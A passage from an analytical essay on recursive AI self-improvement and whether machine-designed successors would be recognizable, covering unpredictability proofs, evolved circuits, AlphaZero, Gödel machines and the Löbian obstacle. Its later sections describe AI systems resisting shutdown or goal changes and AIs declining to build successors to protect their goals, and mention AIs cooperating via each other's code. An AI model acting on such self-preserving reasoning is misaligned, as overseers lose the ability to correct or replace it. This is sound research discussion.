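2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Step 3 needs a restriction, because someone with a copy of a chess program and enough paper could in principle work out its next move by following the instructions, without becoming a strong player. The proof works best for a person who has no copy of the system and no more time than the system has. With this restriction, the proof also covers Vinge's weakly superhuman mind, whose decisions a person who thinks equally well might eventually reach, but far too late.

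Yampolskiy adds support from computer science, including Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. People can still often settle the question for a particular program.

Even with the restriction in place, the conclusion is modest. Let P(d) mean that the person can foresee decision d. The proof refutes the claim that P(d) holds for every d, and in logic

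¬∀d P(d) is equivalent to ∃d ¬P(d)

In words, there is at least one decision that the person cannot foresee. It does not follow that the person can foresee none of them, ∀d ¬P(d), which is a much stronger statement. For example, a chess novice can predict the move of a grandmaster, a far better player, whenever only one move is legal.

Yampolskiy does not make the stronger claim. He says that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and he distinguishes unpredictability from incomprehensibility, which concerns whether people can understand a system at all. He also quotes critics of Vinge who thought much could be foreseen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected economic rationality to make some behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable, and the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures.

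Yampolskiy's proof does not establish which of a superintelligence's design decisions would be unpredictable. Suppose a superintelligence designs its successor as a transformer. An engineer might have predicted that choice but been wrong about the model's size, its training data and hundreds of other details. Those errors would be enough to satisfy the theorem, even though engineers have been building transformers since 2017.

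Yampolskiy also suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is roughly proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. RandomBlue is a counterexample, since it surprises its opponents but plays badly. Yampolskiy himself quotes an Arbital passage on how a program might be unpredictable to people but less competent than they are, because it searches a part of the possibilities that they handle poorly. Surprise is therefore not a reliable sign of either superior intelligence or strangeness.

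### Unpredicted designs can be familiar

A human invention can also be hard to foresee and still belong to a known family of designs. Anyone who could have described the transformer in full in 2016 would in effect have invented it. When it appeared the next year, specialists could see at once that it was a neural network trained by gradient descent.

Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change a probability, makes the point exact. Let S mean that a successor's design is strange, and U that nobody predicted it in detail. The odds of S after learning U are

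odds(S | U) = odds(S) × P(U | S) / P(U | not S)

A strange design would almost certainly go unpredicted, so P(U | S) is close to 1, but so would a familiar design, because it has so many details. The failure to predict a design is therefore practically no evidence that it will be strange. If P(U | S) is 1 and P(U | not S) is 0.98, someone who began with a 20% probability of strangeness should move to about 20.3%.

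It would be stronger evidence if forecasters with a good record of predicting which family new designs would belong to failed with a machine-made one. P(U | not S) might then be only 0.5, and the same reader should move from 20% to 33%. But Deep Blue and Yampolskiy's proof are about specific choices, and neither shows that forecasts of the family will fail. They also don't show how a machine could approve a successor whose choices it cannot foresee, or whether people would recognize a design once they saw it.

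The strong Event Horizon claim would also undercut predictions about what smarter designers will build. If nothing about such designers were predictable, nobody would be entitled to predict that they will build something outside every known family, or to forecast, as Good did, that ultraintelligent machines will go on to design better ones.

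## What would count as an unrecognizable design

Specialists can fail to predict a design and still recognize it immediately, so the fifth premise, that the better designs lie outside the families people know, needs its own support. Some writers argue that a new mind will probably not resemble any known one because there are vastly more possible minds than people have encountered.

### The space of possible minds

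In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers map the differences among the minds of people, animals and machines, instead of looking for a single line between things with minds and things without them. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, starts from Sloman's paper and equates every mind with a piece of software. On that assumption, infinitely many minds are possible, but only a finite number have existed.

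Yudkowsky uses the size of this space to make a kind of forecast he calls an antiprediction. He explains it in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008) with a news story about a new Australian lottery. A man on the street put his odds of winning at fifty-fifty, because he would either win or not. He treated the two outcomes as equally likely, although one covers a single combination of balls and the other covers millions. Telling him "You won't win" takes almost no special knowledge, though it may sound bold to him. Yudkowsky thinks the same of "aliens won't have a sense of humour". People find this forecast oddly specific because every mind they know has humour, but making it only means not betting on one small region of the space. The equivalent antiprediction about successors is that a machine-designed AI will resemble nothing in the textbooks.

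The lottery example works because every combination has the same chance. Programs in an infinite list can't all have the same chance, because their probabilities must add up to 1. If each had the same probability p, the total would be infinite for any p above zero and zero for p = 0. Describing a typical mind therefore requires giving some programs more weight than others, and which minds count as typical depends on those weights.

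Yudkowsky's antiprediction about speed has a similar problem. He argued that an AI that improves itself explosively will probably need fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or more than 10¹⁹, because the region in between is not very wide. On a two-gigahertz processor, that means less than a week or more than a century. But the region is not very wide only on a logarithmic scale, which gives every factor of ten the same width. Between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ operations, the range up to 10¹⁹ fills 80% of a logarithmic scale and about 10% of a linear one. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "pretty naive".

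A mind can also be unlike ours and still have a design that humans recognize. AlphaZero has no sense of humour, but specialists know exactly what kind of program it is. The antiprediction compares new minds with human minds, whereas the fifth premise compares new designs with every design humans know, including those for machines that are nothing like people.

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues, more cautiously, that the size of the space of possible minds is a reason to distrust any claim about all possible AIs. The same caution applies to the claim that all advanced successors will be unrecognizable.

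### Designs are not drawn at random

The main objection to the design-space argument is that inventors don't choose designs at random. A forum user, stcredzero, raised it in 2012 in *The Design Space of Minds in General*, a discussion thread on Yudkowsky's view. The range of possible AIs may be practically boundless, but a near-term human civilization could invent only a much smaller set of them. In Good's argument the later inventors are machines, which might be able to reach more designs. They would still have to start their search somewhere, and they would keep only some of the designs they found.

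Let r(d) be the chance that a search reaches design d, and s(d) the chance that the developer adopts d once the search has reached it. If S is the sum of r(d) × s(d) over all strange designs and F is the same sum over all familiar ones, then

P(strange) = S / (S + F)

Suppose a million designs would work and 1,000 of them belong to known families. A random draw would give a strange design 99.9% of the time. Now suppose the search begins among familiar designs and is 10,000 times as likely to reach any one of them as any one strange design. The familiar designs then have a total weight of 10,000,000 and the strange ones 999,000, so the chance of a strange result falls to about 9%. If strange designs work better, and the developer is therefore ten times as likely to adopt a strange design that turns up as a familiar one, the chance rises to about 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate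 why the size of the space is not enough to determine the chance of a strange result. That chance also depends on the third and fourth premises, about what the designer can reach and what it would choose.

Selection can also favour familiar traits. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Carl Shulman replied that useful traits will be common among minds and that humans probably have many of them. Rhyme, for example, makes a poem easier to remember for any creature whose memory links words that sound alike, so it may be more than a human quirk. Another reader answered that there are almost certainly many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves.

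In *Can we design a mind*, Sloman (2002) argued that the space of possible designs has an intelligible structure. He was responding to people who regard all evolved minds, from those of humans to those of fleas, as randomly generated tangles that happen to work. If he was right, a specialist who knew that structure might be able to work out where an unfamiliar mind belongs.

### Weak and strong unrecognizability

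A design is weakly unrecognizable if specialists cannot place it in any known family but can understand it once someone explains it. It is strongly unrecognizable if they cannot understand it even with an explanation and plenty of time.

Whether a design is weakly unrecognizable depends on the date, because a design that fits no existing family may later become the first member of a new one. Whether it is strongly unrecognizable depends on what counts as understanding. A fair test is whether specialists can say how a change to the design would alter its behaviour, or can build a working variant, since someone can repeat an explanation without understanding it. The explanation must also be short enough to finish. A design that took a thousand years to explain would be strongly unrecognizable in practice, even if each step were clear.

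Both definitions concern a system's design, not what it has learned. Today's models have a familiar design, but nobody fully understands their weights. If obscure weights made a system unrecognizable, today's models would already qualify, and the fifth premise would be true of systems that people designed. The premise is a stronger claim, about the architecture and the way the system learns.

This distinction is not always sharp. A trained language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its input while its weights stay frozen. The procedure it uses to learn the task is therefore in the weights, and no engineer wrote it. Developers could keep using a standard transformer while more and more of the learning depended on such procedures. Specialists would then recognize the architecture but not know the principle behind most of the learning.

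### A transformer shown to earlier researchers

A transformer turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers. In every layer, each position in the text produces three further lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. The position compares its own query with the keys of the positions it can see, and takes a weighted average of their values:

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√n)

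Here n is the length of the query, and the weights aⱼ add up to 1. Engineers call this step attention. A small conventional network then processes each position separately. The model stacks many such layers.

Suppose three researchers from different earlier periods receive the code, the training procedure and a working model. Their reactions are a matter of judgement, though the state of the field in each period limits the plausible guesses.

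In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made back-propagation widely known. Back-propagation is the standard way to calculate the gradient, working backwards through the layers of a network. A back-propagation specialist from 1986 would soon recognize the transformer as a layered network trained by a familiar method. Attention would probably be new to her, because the network calculates the strengths aⱼ anew for each text, but someone could explain it to her in an afternoon. The size of the network would surprise her more than its design.

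Good would have recognized less of the design in 1965. He expected vast artificial neural circuitry working in parallel, so the general type of system would be familiar. He would not find his own learning rule, in which connection strengths move up or down one step at a time, and back-propagation would be new to him. As a statistician, he would recognize the task of predicting text, since Claude Shannon had studied it for English, letter by letter, in 1951. The rest requires only calculus, probability and some algebra, so Good could learn it in a few weeks at most.

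A researcher in symbolic AI in 1956 would have the most trouble recognizing the transformer. The field's leading program was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote to prove theorems by manipulating formulas. He would search the transformer for symbols, rules and a list of steps to try, and find mostly multiplication and addition. He might have heard of nerve nets, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published a mathematical model of them in 1943, but their units were either on or off. He could loosely class the transformer as a nerve net, or deny that it was a thinking machine at all. He could still learn how it works, because back-propagation is the chain rule of calculus applied repeatedly. It might be harder to persuade him that such a procedure produces fluent English without being given a grammar.

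The transformer is close to weakly unrecognizable for the researcher of 1956. It is not strongly unrecognizable to any of the three, if understanding it means understanding its plan. No teacher could tell them what most of the individual weights do, but specialists in 2026 don't know that either.

The transformer is an example biased towards designs that people can understand, because people invented it. A machine could design a successor without anyone having to understand it first.

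### An evolved circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to create a working design that no person had thought of. A genetic algorithm produces designs by copying the better ones with random changes. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the work in full.

The circuit ran on a chip made of small cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of cells, and 1,800 bits specified what the cells did and how they connected to their neighbours. That allows 2¹⁸⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10⁵⁴². The task, which many people thought was impossible, was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock, and each cell passed on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while the tones' periods were about 100,000 times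 longer.

The algorithm began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two frequencies. The next generation contained an exact copy of the best configuration and 49 offspring, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. The best member of the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped after about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

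The experiment also illustrates, on a small scale, why designs are not random draws. The algorithm made roughly 250,000 trials, a negligible fraction of the 10⁵⁴² possible configurations, and succeeded because very small improvements led from one circuit to the next. Earlier attempts failed because the score recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1.

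Only 32 cells in the finished circuit mattered, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. When Thompson fixed one of these at a constant value, performance still fell severely. The chip's designers had meant its cells to be logic gates, but the circuit used them as analog components. Thompson wrote that some of the waveforms during its evolution "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The circuit worked perfectly only over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved. Moving it to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, though another 100 generations restored its performance.

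Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to explain the circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They found that the circuit responds to the length of each pulse in the tone. During a pulse, all the feedback loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, and measurements of power use and internal signals detected no activity. Yet within 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ended, the output reflected how long it had lasted. Thompson and Layzell simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version worked. They guessed that a charge somewhere in the silicon slowly built up or drained away, but could not confirm this.

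The engineers explained how the rest of the circuit turns this faint trace into a steady output, and worked out that the unconnected cells probably act by slightly changing the delays of nearby signals. Although they had not identified the circuit's central mechanism, they could answer the important practical question of whether it was reliable. They judged that it was very unlikely to go wrong over long periods, because every pulse resets it.

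A specialist in digital circuits could not have classified this design as a digital one, so by that standard it is weakly unrecognizable. Thompson could still describe it as a set of transistors interacting in continuous time. There is little evidence that it is strongly unrecognizable. Two researchers failed to find one physical effect in one chip, but better instruments might have revealed it, and nothing suggests that it would be too hard to understand.

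Thompson attributed part of the circuit's strangeness to the way it was designed. People make design manageable by dividing a system into parts, limiting how the parts interact and repeating this at higher levels. A genetic algorithm can produce a working circuit without anyone understanding it, so the circuit does not need to be divided this way. An AI system that designed by reasoning might need such divisions as much as engineers do, and its designs would then be easier to follow than Thompson's circuit.

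### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

People designed AlphaZero, but it learned chess only from its own games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) nevertheless reports many human chess concepts inside the trained network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) describes a search for chess concepts that people lack and an attempt to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

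They represented a concept as a list of numbers v that can be compared with the network's internal activity z. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so for each position they had a line of play that it preferred and others that it rated lower. They then searched for a v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. The concept is something that is more present all the way along the better line. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.)

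Many of the candidate concepts were already known or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples. They chose a version that rarely agreed with the final one on the relevant positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe those concepts consistently better than patterns from human games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

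Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles built on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
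| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one line that follows, White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and has the better position, but without the pawn move the same sacrifice would lose. Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice pieces, but the combination is new, and a grandmaster called it useful but "not natural".

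The result supports a modest claim. The grandmasters at first missed three quarters of the moves, so they faced Vingean uncertainty about a stronger player's choices, but they could follow many of those choices afterwards. However, the study had only four grandmasters and no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for more counterintuitive moves. The abstract of the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The abstract of the 2025 version does not repeat this.

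The method was unlikely to find knowledge that humans cannot understand. It searched only for concepts represented by a single direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, and kept only those that another network could learn from a few examples. The study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge is probably teachable, but it does not estimate how much. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the examples of a concept had in common, even for the concepts they taught.

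### From moves and circuits to AI designs

A chess move is a poor substitute for an AI design because it is a choice within rules that people wrote, and a grandmaster can check it by playing out a few variations. To check a new way of building AI, a developer may have to train a large system. The concepts in the study are also part of what AlphaZero learned, so they are evidence about unfamiliar weights within a familiar design. They are relevant to the fifth premise mainly if a system's real method of learning moves into its weights.

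Thompson's circuit is a better substitute because it is an actual design whose mechanism no person planned. If two experts could not fully explain its 32 cells, a machine-made system with billions of interacting parts could be far harder to explain. But the circuit was obscure partly because it had to work on only one chip. AI developers want to run the same system on thousands of chips, and a design that relied on the quirks of one would fail on the others. Thompson suggested reducing this dependence by scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

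Researchers could adapt the grandmaster study to test AI designs. They would give specialists the code of a machine-made system without saying where it came from, and ask which family it belonged to. After an explanation of the design, the specialists would predict how particular changes affect its performance, and the researchers would train the altered versions to check. A comparison group would do the same with an unfamiliar human design. If the specialists could not name the family, that would be evidence of weak unrecognizability. If they still could not predict the effects of changes after much longer study, and the comparison group did better, that would be preliminary evidence of strong unrecognizability.

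## Formal models of machines that rewrite themselves

Once machines design machines, each generation has to judge the designs of the next. Several theorists have modelled that judgement mathematically. Their models describe idealized machines that nobody has built, but the results help show how much of an original design must survive and what kind of successor a careful designer would approve.

### A machine that proves before it rewrites

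Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 what formal systems cannot prove about themselves. The program starts with four components:

- A problem solver, which deals with the outside world. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm and need not be a good one.
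- A utility function u, which states the goal formally. A typical choice is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
- A set of axioms, which describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the cost of each operation, the utility function and whatever is known about the environment.
- A proof searcher, which runs many small programs that write proofs and propose rewrites.

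The machine carries out a rewrite when it has proved, from its axioms, that

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem holds that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes on these grounds is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows because "keep searching" includes every rewrite the machine would find and adopt later, so a proof that switching beats searching already covers those alternatives. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck at a local optimum. This bears on the third premise, that the designer can reach the better designs from where it starts, because the machine can switch to any program, however different, if it can prove the switch worthwhile.

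A machine can be "optimal" in this sense without finding the best design. Suppose it has 100 days left and earns one unit of reward a day. It has found a rewrite that would earn 10 a day, and another 90 days of searching would find one that earns 50. Waiting brings 90 × 1 + 10 × 50 = 590 units and switching at once brings at least 100 × 10 = 1,000, so the machine switches.

The search is also extremely slow. The searcher gives each proof-writing program w a share of its time equal to a probability P(w). If w needs f steps to produce the proof, the search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps. In a language with ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions can have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which multiplies the running time by 10²⁰. A Gödel machine may speed up its own searcher, but it first has to find a proof that doing so is useful.

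### What has to survive a rewrite

A rewrite can replace the problem solver, the axioms, the proof searcher and even the utility function, provided the change counts as an improvement under the old one. The only exceptions are a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock. Schmidhuber adds that a machine with a lifetime of 100 years might spend ten of them building itself a faster computer, so none of the original design has to survive.

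This freedom does not always produce a sophisticated machine. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software and become, in Schmidhuber's word, "dumb".

Schmidhuber expected most rewrites to be modest, because it is often easier to prove that a limited change is useful. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make, the machine can prove that the change is worth making without calculating the utility of making it or of leaving the code as it is. A proof for an entirely new architecture is unlikely to be so short.

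A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and its proofs can use only its axioms and observations, so it could never adopt some strange designs. It would reject Thompson's evolved circuit, which used logic gates as analog components, if its axioms described the chip as a set of logic gates. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) mentions another case, in which a genetic algorithm was set to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A search on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have found this solution, and a machine reasoning from the same description could not have proved that it worked.

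### Convergence on expected utility

Schmidhuber's rule does not determine what later versions of the machine will have in common. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argues in roughly five steps that self-improving systems converge on an architecture from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

1. A system with goals prefers some outcomes to others.
2. Inconsistent preferences cost it something by its own standards. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap, three swaps leave it with what it had at the start, minus three payments.
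3. A system that can examine and change itself will find such faults and remove them.
4. Preferences without such faults satisfy a short list of axioms. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if to maximize expected utility.
5. So self-improving systems approach this pattern of choice, whether they began as neural networks, theorem provers or evolved programs.

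The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all the states s that might result, of the probability of each state times its value:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

Step 3 assumes that the system notices its faults and that repairing them is worth the effort, but an inconsistency that nobody exploits may not be worth removing. Step 4 is too strong, because a system can avoid losses like those in step 2 without satisfying all the axioms. For example, it might have no ranking between some options and refuse any swap that leaves it with something worse than an option it gave up earlier.

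Even if all five steps hold, the systems converge only in their pattern of choices. That pattern is all "as if" describes, and very different mechanisms can produce it. Deep Blue evaluated positions with rules people had written, and AlphaZero learned to evaluate them from its own games, yet both chose moves for their prospects of winning. No real system can calculate the sum exactly. A world described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, so every system must approximate the answer, and designs can differ greatly in how they do so. A transformer and a machine from no known family could come equally close to the ideal. Omohundro's argument therefore helps an observer predict what a successor will choose, which Vinge doubted was possible, but it doesn't show whether specialists would recognize the successor's design.

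### Löb's theorem and the trustworthy successor

Expected utility theory is a poor model of a machine judging a smarter successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the theory assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent could read its successor's code and work out everything the successor would do. A real machine cannot do this, for the same reason that Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves. Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning reliably about a smarter agent without predicting each of its actions.

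*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action and takes a different one only if it has a proof, in some formal theory T, that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose it is considering building a successor that works the same way and uses the same T. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will depart from its default only when T proves the departure to be at least as good. To approve the successor, the parent must also prove that whatever T proves is true.

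Write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent needs

□φ → φ

for every statement φ of the form "this action is at least as good as the default", because it does not know which action the successor will take. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any theory T that contains enough arithmetic:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

T can therefore prove □φ → φ, the statement that φ holds if T proves it, only when T also proves φ. nLab's *Löb's theorem* describes the result as a generalization of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The connection is easiest to see when φ is "0 = 1", because □φ → φ then amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore also proves that 0 = 1.

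If the parent could prove □φ → φ for every action, T would already prove that every action is at least as good as the default. The default would then be the worst possible choice, which is not true of any sensible default. So the parent cannot approve the successor by this reasoning, even when the rewrite is obviously safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

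T becomes inconsistent if it is given an axiom stating that its own proofs are trustworthy. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button at some point. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its later self will either press the button or have proof that the button will still get pressed. Either way the goal is met, so it does nothing. Each later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

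The known ways around the obstacle all limit the successor. A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but a parent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites in a row. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each justifies trust in the next, so the rewriting need never stop, but the parent can then trust only certain kinds of proof, such as proofs that the AI does not destroy the world before any given time. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, which would preserve some of the original design by rule. Replacing proofs with probabilities avoids part of the difficulty, but Fallenstein showed that one such system also puts off pressing the button. Limited memory and speed do not by themselves remove the obstacle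 for real machines, since Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for programs with such limits.

The obstacle also applies to Gödel machines. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine cannot prove this, so it cannot approve another Gödel machine that uses the same axioms. Fallenstein and Soares found a further problem. The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than continuing unchanged, but it cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they are, the unchanged machine might later "prove" anything and happen to choose the best possible policy, so it cannot show that the rewrite is better. Schmidhuber's rule permits a complete redesign, but on this analysis the machine could justify very few redesigns. In their own model, and under certain assumptions about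 the environment, Fallenstein and Soares could justify minor changes that left the overall architecture intact.

### Successors that a parent can analyse

The Löbian obstacle arises when a parent has to trust its successor's reasoning, but not when it can prove directly what the successor will do, as it might for a simple controller with a fixed set of responses. A designer that requires proof will therefore favour successors it can analyse, with parts that have known functions and affect one another in limited ways. Large trained networks and circuits like Thompson's are poor candidates.

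This preference could lead to a break with deep learning. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests that an AI based on gradient descent might work out how to build a much more comprehensible one. Such a system might be weakly unrecognizable, but probably not strongly so. However, a design that a superhuman parent can analyse may still be too complicated for people. A simple program can easily check a billion-line proof that no person could read. Such a proof might also establish that a design is better than the default without showing how changing the design would alter its behaviour.

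Real designers may not need proof. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real-world agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015). Some recent systems replace proof with testing, which is much easier but gives weaker guarantees.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic check can accept all real improvements and nothing else. For any check V that always finishes and either accepts or rejects an update, there is a program q that runs V on q's own code, then works badly if V accepts it and well if V rejects it. V is therefore wrong about q either way. The result also covers checks that use chance and may err up to a third of the time.

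A check can be reliable if it runs a limited number of candidates for a limited time, but only for the score it measures in that time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls.

A designer that never wants to approve a bad successor must therefore reject some good ones. The theorem does not imply that the rejected designs are the strange ones, since q is a contrived example. But a designer that approves only what it can analyse will probably reject unfamiliar designs more often. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) gives another reason to expect this, arguing that the value of a new concept, such as entropy, may appear only in problems that people could not state before they had the concept. Similarly, a test written for existing kinds of AI could undervalue a new kind.

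### Whether the designer would choose a radical successor

The fourth premise is that the designer would build the better designs within its reach. A more capable successor would usually serve the designer's goal better, but only if it keeps that goal. Omohundro (2008) argued that having a goal would be enough to make even a chess-playing robot resist being turned off, unless its builders took special care. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains how similar reasoning applies to the goal itself. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will, by default, try to prevent changes to that goal, because a later version with a different goal would probably make fewer.

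A designer that wants its successors to keep its goal has the most reason to avoid radical redesigns. Suppose keeping the present design is worth 1 to the designer and a successor that loses the goal is worth nothing. A minor redesign would double what the designer achieves and has a 95% chance of keeping the goal, so its expected value is 1.9. If a radical redesign has only a 30% chance of keeping the goal, it must multiply the designer's achievements by more than 6.3 to be the better choice. These numbers are invented, but any designer that is less confident in an unfamiliar successor keeping the goal will require a larger gain from it.

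In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that most AI systems would want to improve themselves. He argues that a more capable system threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people: high capability is compatible with any goal, almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources, and nobody knows a reliable way to instil the right goal. Salib adds that words such as "fear" can be metaphors here, because the argument only requires systems to act as if they had such states.

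Copying the goal into the successor may not help. Suppose an AI receives credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. If it gives its successor the same rule, the successor receives credit only for its own paperclips, and the two compete for steel. The parent could instead give both programs a single shared goal, or edit its own code. But goals may drift as a system changes, and in a shorter version of the paper Salib notes that a successor whose goals had drifted would not want to change back. Catching the drift in advance would probably require the AI to understand its own internal workings in detail.

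Salib argues that whether an AI would act on these reasons depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognize the danger of doing so, and to give a successor the right goals. An AI that can improve itself before it recognizes the danger may do so without knowing the risk. One that recognizes the danger but cannot yet control a successor's goals has reason to wait. Salib thinks the second order is more likely, because people of ordinary intelligence already understand the danger but still don't know how to give an AI the right goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

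The rivalry in the paperclip example depends on how the goal is worded. An AI that wants paperclips no matter who makes them has no reason to object to a successor that replaces it and makes more. Salib's argument then rests on the risk that the successor's goal will change. That risk is smaller when the AI only runs its existing design faster or on more chips, so an AI persuaded by his argument might still keep improving itself within a family of designs that humans recognize.

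AI systems may also not get their way, because a company can order them to design a successor regardless of their preferences. Salib notes that the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of human extinction from AI. Their companies kept building more capable systems, and Salib suggests that an arms race may explain this.

Competition makes the fourth premise easier to satisfy, because it may take only one willing designer. If ten independent developers each have a 10% chance of building a radical successor, the chance that at least one does so is

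1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

But competition also rewards whatever pays off soonest, so a company under pressure might well prefer the next transformer.

Salib expects AI systems to escape such races more easily than people do, because research in game theory suggests that programs can cooperate where people often fail. Löb's theorem, which also prevents a parent from trusting its successor, helps to explain how. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Let φ be "both cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program can find it and will cooperate, so □φ → φ is provable. By Löb's theorem φ is then provable too, and both cooperate. However, this requires code that the programs can prove things about, and today's models consist mostly of weights that nobody can analyse in this way. Their owners would also have to let them read each other's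 code.

Salib's objection would be much weaker if the designer learned to verify that a successor will keep its goals. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that systems which modify themselves should have to attach a proof to each modification, and thinks that progress in program verification and language models makes this worth trying. How strange the successors would be depends on which designs can be verified. If verification works only for orderly designs with clearly separated parts, successors will at least be open to analysis. If it works for any system, however tangled, the designer could safely choose successors that no person could understand.

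## Whether insight keeps paying: the dispute since 2008

A designer that can verify its successors still has to find better designs. The second premise is that much better designs exist and that a designer can keep finding them through insight. Chalmers pointed out that the gains might shrink with each generation, and since 2008 several writers have tried to work out whether they would.

### Deep insights and small ones

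*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights about cognition would bring large gains, and that an AI could use each gain to find the next. Hanson thought that progress came mainly from many small pieces of content and from tools that improve together.

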